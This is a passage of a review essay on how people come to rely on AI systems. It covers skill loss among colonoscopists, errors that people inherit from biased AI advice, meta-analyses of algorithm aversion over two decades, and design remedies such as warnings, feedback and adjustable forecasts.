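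The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been unenthusiastic about the tool. If they ignored it, it is unlikely to have eroded their skill. The inexperienced doctors benefited from the AI, but they also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

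A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a reassuring signal. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few showed no significant change in how they learnt. But this study has the same problem with time, since doctors may improve for many reasons over three years. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a temporary drop in unaided detection plausible but do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

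### Six months of problem-solving with ChatGPT

General-purpose chatbots might affect a wider range of skills, but the evidence is weaker. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff on a German campus three times over about six months. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave had not been in the first, and at least 13 had dropped out by the third.

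Daily use of AI rose from 11 of 21 people in the first wave to 22 of 23 in the last. Some of this rise may reflect who stayed in the study, since keen users are probably more willing to keep answering questions about AI.

Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Reported accuracy fell as the problems got harder, from 95.2 per cent to 81.0, 66.7 and 47.8 per cent, but this is not evidence that anyone became worse over the six months. The first three percentages correspond to 20, 17 and 14 people out of 21, and the last to 11 out of 23, so the figures may come from different waves or leave out people who skipped a question.

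On the hardest problem, confidence in the answers exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. People who cannot tell that an answer is wrong will struggle to check a machine's work. But the confidence question was for people who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figure covered everyone, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups. The study had no control group and used no statistical tests. Participants could also use ChatGPT during the problems, so the study did not measure what they could still do without it.

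### Errors that outlast the machine

Long use can also teach people something false. In experiments by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors after it was gone. The pair built on this work in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), in which participants judged from pictures of tissue whether patients had a fictitious disease. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended on which colour was more common. Participants first had to pass a practice test.

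Most participants then classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for 50 samples and wrong for the other 10, which all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

The experiments also tested whether a message shown at the start would protect people from the AI's errors. In Experiment 1, some participants read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80 per cent were correct. Experiments 2 and 3 used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

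| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither (59) | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned (100) | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned (98) | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned (81) | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned (84) | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned but never had the AI (78) | 4% | 6% |

Experiment 3 gives the clearest evidence of inherited errors, because it included people who never saw the AI's advice. They made few mistakes, so the task was easy. People who had used the AI without a warning made about four times as many of these errors after it was turned off. Most users in both groups said they had noticed the AI's errors. On average they put its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 16.7, but knowing this did not fully protect them from repeating its errors.

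The evidence for warnings is less clear. After the AI was turned off, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in Experiments 1 or 3. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning worked in Experiment 3 because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the people who never had the AI. That is weak support, because a non-significant difference does not show that there was no difference. The warned group still made these errors in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for people who never had the AI. Experiment 2 is better evidence, with a clear difference between the groups over the whole task (p = 0.005).

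Inherited errors were less common with a warning in all three experiments. Combining the published averages gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 6 to 17, so a warning probably helps somewhat. But it did little in Experiment 3 while the AI was still on, and neither kind of message significantly changed how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

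The experiments do not show how long the errors last. In Experiments 2 and 3, the task took about 14 minutes, and the unaided samples immediately followed the assisted ones. Participants had feedback during practice, but regular feedback afterwards might have removed the errors quickly. In a workplace where people do not see the results, they would have less chance to unlearn the errors.

### Why this is not automation bias

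Participants had no machine to follow in the last part of these experiments, so their error there was not automation bias. It had become part of their own judgement, and switching off the system or hiding its advice would not have removed it.

Studies that measure automation bias by counting switches from a correct first judgement to the machine's wrong answer can miss errors that users have learned from the machine. Suppose a new user alone correctly judges ten cases that the machine gets wrong, then switches to the machine's answer in three. The measured bias is 30 per cent. A year later, the same user has absorbed the machine's rule, gets those three cases wrong from the start and keeps the right answer in the other seven. The measured bias is now zero, so a researcher could conclude that the user has recovered, even though the user still makes three errors.

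Inherited errors also weaken the common safeguard of asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's. If a person has learnt from the machine, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet may become slow at adding long columns by hand but can still notice a total that is ten times too large. The lost speed does no harm as long as a computer is available and the accountant can still spot serious errors.

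People can also learn good rules from automated systems, by the same process through which they pick up bad ones. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because the clinicians had worked out its criteria. Whether this improves their decisions depends on the criteria. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later achieved better quality measures in their own colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

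Losing some unaided skill can also be worth accepting if the machine adds more than the person loses. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, as in the trials, and regular use lowers the rate by 6.0 points when it is off, as the Polish study might suggest. Overall detection then improves if the AI is on in more than 43 per cent of examinations. It was on in 53 per cent of the Polish examinations counted after its introduction, which would give a net gain of about 1.5 points.

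That conclusion may be wrong if the doctors in the trials also worked with AI on other days. Their unaided rate may already have fallen, which would make the AI look better than it was. In the extreme case, the gain over the original rate would be only 8.1 − 6.0 = 2.1 points, and the same mix of examinations would produce a net loss of about 1.7 points. To settle this, researchers need to know how well doctors performed before any of them used AI.

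### Telling harmless loss from harmful loss

Most studies do not measure whether people can still reason well on their own after long use of an automated system. In the position paper *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions and measures accuracy, trust or reliance straight afterwards. Some studies run longer, including one of logistics professionals whose trust in a planning system grew although they recognised its flaws. These longer studies track whether people rely on the system appropriately, but not how well they reason without it.

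Good performance with a machine can hide whether a person's own skill and judgement have improved. De Jong cites one study in which chatbots improved people's results but made them overconfident about their own accuracy, and another in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use AI feedback. The chess result may also reflect differences between the players, since those most eager to learn may choose more demanding feedback.

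He also warns that measures meant to preserve skill can lose their effect. People who see the same daily prompt to think carefully may learn to dismiss it, and people who reflect only when prompted may not be able to reflect without it. This is a reason to be cautious about the warnings in the tissue experiments, which people saw once, before a short task.

A more informative study would randomly assign some staff to use a system for several months and others to work without it. Researchers would test both groups beforehand and at intervals, sometimes with the system off and sometimes with errors planted in its output. They would then take the system away and keep testing. In medicine, the tests could use recorded examinations so that no patient would be at risk.

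If users did worse without the system but still caught the planted errors, they would have lost a skill they don't need for supervising it, so the loss would matter only when the system was unavailable. If they also caught fewer planted errors than before, they would have become worse supervisors, which would be harmful even if the system never broke down. If their performance quickly returned to its old level after the system was removed, that would suggest the decline came from a habit of attention. A slow return would suggest that they had to relearn the skill.

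The tests should also include people who started work after the system arrived. An experienced doctor may recover a neglected skill within weeks, but a trainee who has always used the system may never have learned it.

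## Whether attitudes have shifted across two decades of studies

Trainees who have never worked without a system may bring different attitudes to it than their older colleagues, because they grew up with better and more familiar machines. Attitudes in a population can therefore change even if no individual changes their mind. Two teams looked for such a change in 2025 by sorting old experiments by date in meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies.

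*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combines 440 effect sizes from 172 studies published between 2002 and 2023, with 76,142 participants in total. Each effect size compares people's response to AI with their response to a human in the same role. The average was −0.21, so people responded somewhat less favourably to AI. Zehnle and colleagues call this aversion, a term they use for opinions and feelings as well as choices, so it covers more than giving an algorithm's advice too little weight.

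They divided the responses into judgements (of competence or performance, for example), feelings and behaviour. The table gives the averages from *Descriptive Statistics*, the file of results they posted online.

| Published | Number of effects | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
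| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the latest period, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but they still felt worse about it and were less willing to use it. Among judgements, feelings and behaviour, only judgements improved in every period. The early figures come from 14 effects split among these three kinds of response, so one or two unusual articles could have produced any of them. The recent change in behaviour, from −0.32 to −0.19, could easily be chance.

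The change in the overall average is more convincing. The average barely moved over the first three periods, then went from −0.42 to −0.12, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This looks more like a single step than a steady trend.

ChatGPT probably had little to do with that step. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the newest articles in the data are from 2023. Experiments usually take months or years to reach a journal, so most of these participants must have answered before they could have used it. The data are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to AI now that many use chatbots every day.

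Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with 119,358 participants and found an average effect size of −0.15. Their analysis included publication year and 21 other features of the studies, such as whether the AI gave advice or acted by itself, and whether participants could earn a bonus. With the other features held constant, each later year of publication was associated with a rise of 0.020 in the effect size (p = 0.027).

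The two teams searched much the same literature, so they probably included many of the same experiments. Their agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but it is weaker evidence than matching results from two independent groups of participants.

### Where a straight line would lead

If the average of −0.15 kept rising by 0.020 a year, aversion would reach zero in 7.5 years (0.15/0.020), but this forecast is unreliable.

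The yearly rise is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.009, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.002 to 0.038. Aversion would take about 4 years to disappear at the top of that range and more than 60 at the bottom.

The starting point is also wrong. Because −0.15 is an average over all the studies, it applies to their average date, not to 2025. If that date were 2019, for instance, the line would reach zero in mid-2026.

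The two numbers are also calculated differently, because the average of −0.15 doesn't adjust for differences between studies, while the yearly rise of 0.020 is for studies that are alike in the other 21 features. Those features can change too. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.335 lower when the AI acted by itself than when it only gave advice. If the share of studies with such AI rose by 30 percentage points, the average would fall by 0.3 × 0.335, or about 0.10, which would cancel five years of the trend. Such a rise could well happen as companies sell more AI agents.

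Finally, the line continues past zero. Twenty-five years after crossing it, the line would predict a preference for AI of 0.5, which nobody has good reason to expect. The step in Zehnle and colleagues' data is another reason for caution about extrapolating, because a line fitted to a step can keep rising long after the change is over.

### Better machines or different studies

The average could have moved because people became used to AI, because AI became better, or because researchers changed what they studied.

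The last possibility matters because the response to AI depends heavily on a study's design. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.83 for robots and −0.24 for algorithms. It was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. Aversion can therefore disappear when a study compares AI with a layperson instead of a doctor, even if attitudes have not changed.

The posted results do not give the mix of studies in each period, but the totals limit how much any one change in the mix could explain. For example, only 13 effects involve robots. Even if all 13 belonged to 2015–2019, they would be 13 per cent of the 97 effects in that period. With a gap of 0.59 between robots and algorithms, that share would explain about 0.08 of the total shift of 0.30.

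| Change in the mix of studies after 2019 | Gap in effect size | Largest possible change in share | Most it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer robots | 0.59 | 13 points | 0.08 |
| Fewer studies in which each person saw both AI and human | 0.19 | 48 points | 0.09 |
| More comparisons with a non-expert human | 0.27 | 28 points | 0.07 |
| More AI with limited autonomy | 0.23 | 29 points | 0.07 |

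None of the four changes could explain even a third of the shift by itself. Together they could explain all of it, but only if each was as large as the totals allow and in the right direction, which is very unlikely. A more ordinary change in the mix might explain a small part of the shift.

Li and colleagues' analysis helps here because it adjusts for the AI's role and for whether participants saw both options, though not for whether the human was an expert.

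Neither analysis can separate the effect of better machines from that of greater familiarity. Li and colleagues did include perceived capability, and it had the largest effect of all. Acceptance was 0.475 higher when participants thought the AI more capable than humans, a difference equal to about 24 years of the trend. But only 21 of the 287 effects came from studies where this was clear. In the others, participants had to rely on their own idea of how good AI was, and people probably had a higher opinion of it in 2022 than in 2005. The yearly rise may therefore be largely due to people correctly noticing that machines had improved.

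Experimental evidence suggests that familiarity also matters. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 1,199 people in two studies to judge mistakes by humans and algorithms. When participants read that humans usually made the decision in question, they judged an algorithm's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a human. When they read that algorithms usually made it, the difference shrank or disappeared, and it reversed when they were asked who should make such decisions in future.

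This suggests that aversion to algorithms could fade as using them becomes normal, even if they don't improve. But participants only read a sentence about what was normal, and living through the change might have a weaker or stronger effect.

Fashions in publishing are another possible cause. After the 2015 paper on algorithm aversion, new evidence of aversion was easy to recognise as a contribution. After Logg and colleagues published the opposite result in 2019, journals had reason to publish findings of appreciation too. Li and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, but the standard tests check for missing small or non-significant studies and would not detect a change in which significant results researchers thought worth writing up.

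### Hypothetical and real choices

Many of the experiments ask people to imagine a situation and say what they would prefer. Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund proposed in 2024 that this explains much of the conflict between studies that find aversion and studies that find appreciation, because people show aversion in hypothetical choices and appreciation in real judgements. If they are right, the trend could be partly due to researchers using more realistic tasks, and the lasting aversion found in earlier studies may have existed only in answers to questionnaires.

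Zehnle and colleagues make the related claim that effects are smaller in more realistic studies, but their posted results do not show this for any single feature of realism.

| Feature | Average without it | Average with it | Effects with it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field setting | −0.21 | −0.25 | 21 | 0.80 |
| Real incentives | −0.22 | −0.16 | 52 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour as the outcome | −0.23 | −0.14 | 67 | 0.29 |
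| Pictures, sound or video instead of text only | −0.20 | −0.26 | 43 | 0.68 |

Two of the four differences go in the expected direction and two go the other way. Studies that combine several realistic features might still show a smaller effect. The evidence from field settings is too thin to support the claim or rule it out. There are only 21 effects, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2. Li and colleagues had just 7 effects from real-world settings.

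The two meta-analyses differ on incentives. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.36 higher when participants could earn something extra, after adjusting for the other features. This supports Logg and Schlund, since people with money at stake have more reason to choose the better adviser. But in the same model, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes, which does not fit the idea that people only say they dislike AI. Without the adjustments, behaviour and attitudes hardly differed. The findings are confusing partly because researchers often count an imagined choice as behaviour.

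Individual experiments also show that hypothetical questions do not always produce aversion to algorithms. In *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article, consumers considered a range of hypothetical decisions about themselves and preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their answers. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people facing a simple choice between a human and an algorithm split about equally.

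Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their income with help from either an expert or an algorithm. Each option had an expected return of 3 or 21 per cent, and either let the participant make the final decision or did not. The researchers varied these terms in the same way for the expert and the algorithm, so neither had an advantage overall. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), and the average was 3.75, slightly towards the expert.

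That difference was not statistically significant, and Schaap and colleagues conclude from their three experiments that there is little evidence of aversion as a default. But the effect size in this experiment was −0.11, with a rough interval from −0.24 to 0.03. The interval includes the averages from both meta-analyses, so the result is equally consistent with a small general aversion and with none. People who strongly object to the idea of a default aversion and people who defend it may be disagreeing about an effect this small.

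Imaginary choices can't explain all aversion either. Participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments earned real money for accuracy, and many still chose the worse forecaster. Logg and Schlund's distinction probably explains some of the disagreement between studies, but seeing the algorithm err also matters.

### When people want personal treatment

A third meta-analysis explains the differences between studies without using time. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task that meets both conditions. Where both conditions held, the average effect was 0.27 in favour of AI. Where either was missing, it was 0.50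 against AI.

The paper's supplement also gives averages for four groups of decisions, split at the median ratings for capability and for the need for personal treatment.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

If these differences also describe what happens as machines improve, better AI would turn strong aversion into mild appreciation for decisions such as sales forecasts. It would barely reduce aversion for decisions where people want someone to consider their particular case (−0.40 to −0.36). Aversion would then be temporary for the first kind of decision and last much longer for the second. However, the table compares different decisions at one time, and they differ in other ways, so this prediction still needs testing.

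It is also unclear whether these perceptions match the participants' own, because coders rated how capable AI seems in each setting. If the coders had today's systems in mind, they may have rated AI as capable at a task where participants in an old experiment would have thought it useless.

The supplement lists publication year among the features that Qin and colleagues tested, but it gives no result for year. The abstract names several features that made a difference, including the type of AI and the country's unemployment rate, but not year. They may have found no strong trend, though the abstract's omission of year is poor evidence for this.

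They found that aversion was stronger in countries where more people use the internet, which counts against the idea that familiarity with technology removes aversion. But those countries also tend to be richer and have better human services, so people there may have better alternatives to AI.

### Age, date and year of birth

Even a perfect series of studies would leave a basic question open. Attitudes might depend on how old people are, on the date when researchers ask them, or on when they were born, which determines the technology they grew up with. These three cannot vary independently, because

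age = date − birth year

If 30-year-olds in 2025 are more accepting of AI than 30-year-olds were in 2005, the cause could be either the time they are living in or the year they were born. Following people born in 1975 from 2005 to 2025 keeps birth year fixed, but any change in their attitudes could come from being 20 years older or from living in a different time. Heyselaar's repeat of the politeness experiment compared students in the 2020s with students in the 1990s, so it can't separate the effect of the date from that of birth year.

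More data of the same kind do not help. Suppose acceptance changes by a for each year of age, by p for each calendar year and by c for each later year of birth:

acceptance = a × age + p × date + c × birth year

Since age − date + birth year is always zero, adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from p gives the same predictions. For example, everyone might become more accepting by 0.02 each year, whatever their age (a = 0, p = 0.02, c = 0). Or the date might have no effect, while people become more accepting by 0.02 with each year of age and each generation starts out 0.02 higher than the one born a year earlier (a = 0.02, p = 0, c = 0.02). No survey, however large, could distinguish these two cases.

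If attitudes depend on when people are surveyed rather than when they were born, a new technology that people distrust could reverse the trend for everyone within a few years. Otherwise, attitudes will change only as one generation replaces another.

Researchers can set the effect of ageing to zero and estimate the other effects if they have good reason to think that ageing itself doesn't matter. If people of every age became more accepting in the same year, an event in that year is a far better explanation than ageing or generational differences. Studies of practice with a particular system can avoid this problem, because experimenters can randomly assign who gets the practice.

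Results on age are mixed. In their meta-analysis *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that older tourists resist AI more. People may become more resistant as they age, or older tourists may resist AI because they grew up without computers, in which case the resistance will fade as their generation dies out. Neither Zehnle and colleagues nor Li and colleagues found a clear relationship with age, but they could easily have missed one because they had only the average age of each study's participants, which was usually in the thirties.

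### When use rises and trust does not

Repeated surveys of the public can include the same question every year, which avoids one weakness of meta-analyses. But they usually measure self-reported attitudes, and reported trust need not rise with use. Someone may trust an AI system less each month and still use it every day because an employer requires it, or because it is quick and its errors are easy to fix.

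The share of AI users who trust it can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 use AI, and 70 per cent of them trust it, compared with 40 per cent of the 70 non-users. In total, 49 people trust it (21 users and 28 non-users). Two years later, another 30 people have started to use it, and 40 per cent of them trust it. Trust among users has then fallen from 70 to 55 per cent (33 of 60), although the total is still 49.

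| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI | 30% | 60% |
| Share of users who trust it | 70% | 55% |
| Share of everyone who trusts it | 49% | 49% |

Use could double and trust among users fall by 15 points only because less enthusiastic people had joined. To avoid mistaking this for a change in attitudes, researchers should report trust for the whole population or follow the same people from year to year. If new users followed in this way lose trust, they may be learning about the system's faults, which would make their trust better calibrated if they had expected too much.

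People's stated preferences can also differ from how they use advice. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people sometimes said they preferred human advice, but this preference did not predict whose advice they used. Schaap and colleagues also cite Pew Research Center surveys from 2018 and 2023 as evidence that the public worries about losing control over decisions. People with this worry may still use automation heavily. For example, someone may want a human to make the final decision on a loan application and still follow a navigation app without questioning it.

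Surveys are therefore good evidence of prevailing opinion when people first encounter a system, but weak evidence of how much they rely on it. Repeated measurements of reported trust, frequency of use and the share of wrong outputs that people accept would be much more useful, because the three could move in different directions.

### The prediction that aversion will disappear

In an opinion column, *The end of algorithm aversion*, Chacon (2024) predicts that the bias against algorithms will vanish. He gives two main reasons. First, people increasingly meet algorithms under more attractive names. In a year of posts on X, the share of positive posts minus the share of negative ones was 15 percentage points for "algorithm" and −7 for "machine", but 42 for "artificial intelligence" and 54 for "machine learning". Second, algorithms now make fewer mistakes, and he expects tools like ChatGPT to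 speed up their adoption.

The argument about names is weak. People who post about machine learning on X are hardly typical of the public, and posting cheerfully about a technology is different from deciding to follow its advice. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the averages for "algorithms", "assistants" and "systems" were −0.24, −0.22 and −0.17, so the name made little difference as long as the AI was not a robot. Chacon also recommends more human-like terms, but Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.376 lower for AI with a human-like appearance or way of speaking. However, only 18 of their effects involved such AI, and a human-like name is a milder change than a human-like face.

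His argument about mistakes is stronger. Both meta-analyses found that people respond better to AI that performs well, and Zehnle and colleagues found no significant aversion to AI that was better than the human. If machines keep improving and people notice, average aversion should shrink further. People would also have fewer reasons to lose confidence in a good system if it made fewer mistakes, although someone who has come to expect perfection may react badly to the first error.

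But aversion could persist in many settings even if the average effect rose to zero. After allowing for chance, the true effects in Zehnle and colleagues' data vary between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the average were zero and this spread stayed the same, about a third of settings would still show an aversion stronger than −0.2, and another third an appreciation stronger than 0.2. Individuals differ too. *In Praise of Computation* reports that many people moved towards the algorithm when they learnt something about it, but many others did not move at all.

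On average, the belief that machines are less competent than people has faded, and it may continue to fade. Dislike of machines and reluctance to use them have lasted longer. Aversion may last longest in decisions where people want personal treatment, and there it could depend more on what the machine does than on how accurate it is.

### Less aversion is not better calibration

Whether a rise towards zero is progress depends on how good the AI was, which Zehnle and colleagues recorded where they could.

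| AI's performance compared with the human's | Number of effects | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 28 | −0.53 |
| Equal | 102 | −0.23 |
| Better | 35 | −0.11 |
| Not stated | 275 | – |

Responding less favourably to AI that performs worse is sensible, so the −0.53 in the first row is not evidence of bias. If it rose to zero, people would be making worse decisions. Only the 137 effects in the next two rows, 31 per cent of the total, can be evidence of algorithm aversion. For most of the rest, nobody can say what the right response was, or whether the trend brought people closer to it.

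The same change in behaviour can improve decisions with one system and worsen them with another. Suppose people disagree with a system on 100 cases and begin to follow it in 50 of them instead of 40, without being able to tell when it is right. If the system is right in 80 of the disagreements, the expected number of correct decisions rises from 44 to 50. If it is right in only 30, the number falls from 54 to 50.

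These meta-analyses also cannot show whether automation bias has changed, because they compare responses to AI with responses to humans. People might come to treat human and machine advice alike while accepting more wrong answers from both. None of the three teams estimated a trend in how often people accept a machine's errors, so there is evidence that aversion has declined but no similar evidence about automation bias.

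Such a trend would be hard to detect in existing experiments, because the share of errors that people accept depends so much on how rare and how visible the errors are. It would be easier to measure by giving the aircraft-identification task from the nine-country survey to a new sample of the public every few years, with the same pictures and the same wrong recommendations.

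## Designing systems when it is unclear which biases will last

Designers have to decide how to protect users from a system's errors before anyone knows which biases will fade with practice. If they add warnings and compulsory checks against a bias that would have faded anyway, users may waste time on them for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper on AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, considers the objection that people may adapt to AI agents just as they learnt how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, designers risk building for a transitional period if they treat current findings as permanent.

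The paper replies that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent requires them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is a good reason not to assume that people will adapt as they did to search engines. The paper also cites users' reports that they struggle to stay attentive, but reports from people new to a tool can't show whether the difficulty lasts. Designers can make some progress without knowing whether the biases will last, because the right remedy depends heavily on what is causing the errors.

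### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | A sign of it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | New users misjudge how accurate the system is | Information and practice before they start |
| Failed learning | Experienced users still misjudge it | Show them results, including those of advice they rejected |
| Rare errors | Users know the error rate but miss errors in front of them | Make checks quicker, or automate some of them |
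| Incentives | Users notice an error but follow the system anyway | Change the rules on blame, targets and time |

Introductory information should cover both a system's average accuracy and the kinds of cases in which it fails. In their Georgetown report, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a highly capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones, so practice on a good system can create wrong expectations of a worse one. Warnings helped somewhat in the tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute, but those tasks lasted only minutes.

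Seeing results helped people rely on automated systems more appropriately in the share-price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, and probably in the flood-forecasting experiment by Leffrang and colleagues. Neither experiment withdrew the feedback, so they can't show whether the improvement would last without it.

When errors are rare, the designer has to make checking worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This fits the formula p·d·L > c, since an explanation that takes as long to check as the original problem takes to solve does not lower c. In a summary of medical records, linking each claim to the line that supports it might work better than adding a paragraph of reasons. Training that includes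 system failures can help people notice missed alarms, but the benefit may weaken as the system keeps succeeding.

Better information won't help much when workers follow a system to avoid blame. The accountability experiments suggest that new rules can change this behaviour, at least among students over an hour or so.

### When the remedy fits another cause

In a commentary for Psychiatric Times (2026), a psychiatry resident describes a nurse who swiped away a dashboard of high-risk patients without looking at it. She had four deteriorating patients and a fifth who was refusing medication. A designer who saw only the usage data might conclude that she distrusted the software and try to persuade her that it was accurate, but that would not give her more time to read the dashboard.

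Such a campaign can also do harm. Suppose that software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Staff override 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones, so they make 16 errors, accepting 8 wrong recommendations and rejecting 8 right ones. Their manager attributes all 20 overrides to algorithm aversion and runs a campaign that halves overrides of both kinds. Staff now accept 14 wrong recommendations and reject 4 right ones. Errors have risen to 18, but a manager who tracked only the number of overrides would think the campaign had worked.

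*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested remedies that depended on how much users said they trusted an AI. When trust was above 8 out of 10, users had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could decide. The wait reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. When trust was below 5, a message saying that the AI was thinking appeared for 10 seconds before the recommendation. The message did not help, perhaps because it gave users no evidence that the recommendation was good.

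Tesla's 2023 recall may have targeted drivers' inattention when the problem was their wrong expectations of the car. According to Kahn and colleagues, the software update added alerts and checks but no training, and owners could skip the written summary of the changes. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, the driver had ignored several alerts while watching a film. A driver who believes the car can drive itself has little reason to obey more alerts. In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

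Showing people a system's past results can backfire too. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen an assistant's perfect record were more likely to accept its first wrong answer than students who had not. Displaying past results would have helped people who underrated that assistant, but it was the wrong remedy for people who needed to catch its first error.

### Getting people to use a good algorithm

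Most tested remedies for algorithm aversion try to make people use algorithms more. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies. The average effect was 0.23, which means that about 56 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who received a remedy would show less aversion than a randomly chosen person who did not. For changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm, the effect was 0.55, which corresponds to about 65 per cent of the time.

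Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two approaches: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Either could also increase the use of a bad algorithm. Changes to the setting had a larger effect, but this result comes from comparing different studies, so differences between their tasks may explain part of it. The averages also don't show how long any effect lasts.

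Letting people adjust an algorithm's output is one of the better-tested remedies for algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had people predict students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 participants, 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

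The amount of control people had hardly mattered. In a second study with 816 participants, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust it, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. In a further experiment, letting people adjust another person's forecasts raised the share who chose them from 21 to 41 per cent, about the same increase as for an algorithm. Letting people adjust forecasts may therefore work by satisfying a general wish for some control, which need not fade as people get used to machines.

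A third study, with 818 participants, tested whether people would keep using the model after trying it. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, saw how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80 per cent of each group chose to use the model in some way. The table shows the average errors in the second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
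|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their own methods, so the table alone can't show that limits caused the better results. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment were more accurate overall.

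The study is evidence that people remain willing to use the model after one round of feedback in a single session. In the crowdfunding experiment by Freisinger and colleagues, the advantage of an adjustable algorithm also lasted to the final rounds, but that experiment was just as short.

Limits on how far users can adjust a forecast could be dangerous when the main risk is a rare, large error. If a model's forecast is 40 percentiles too high and the user may change it by only 10, the user has to submit a forecast that is 30 percentiles too high even after noticing the error. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had such knowledge, and limits on adjustment would have stopped them from correcting the worst scores.

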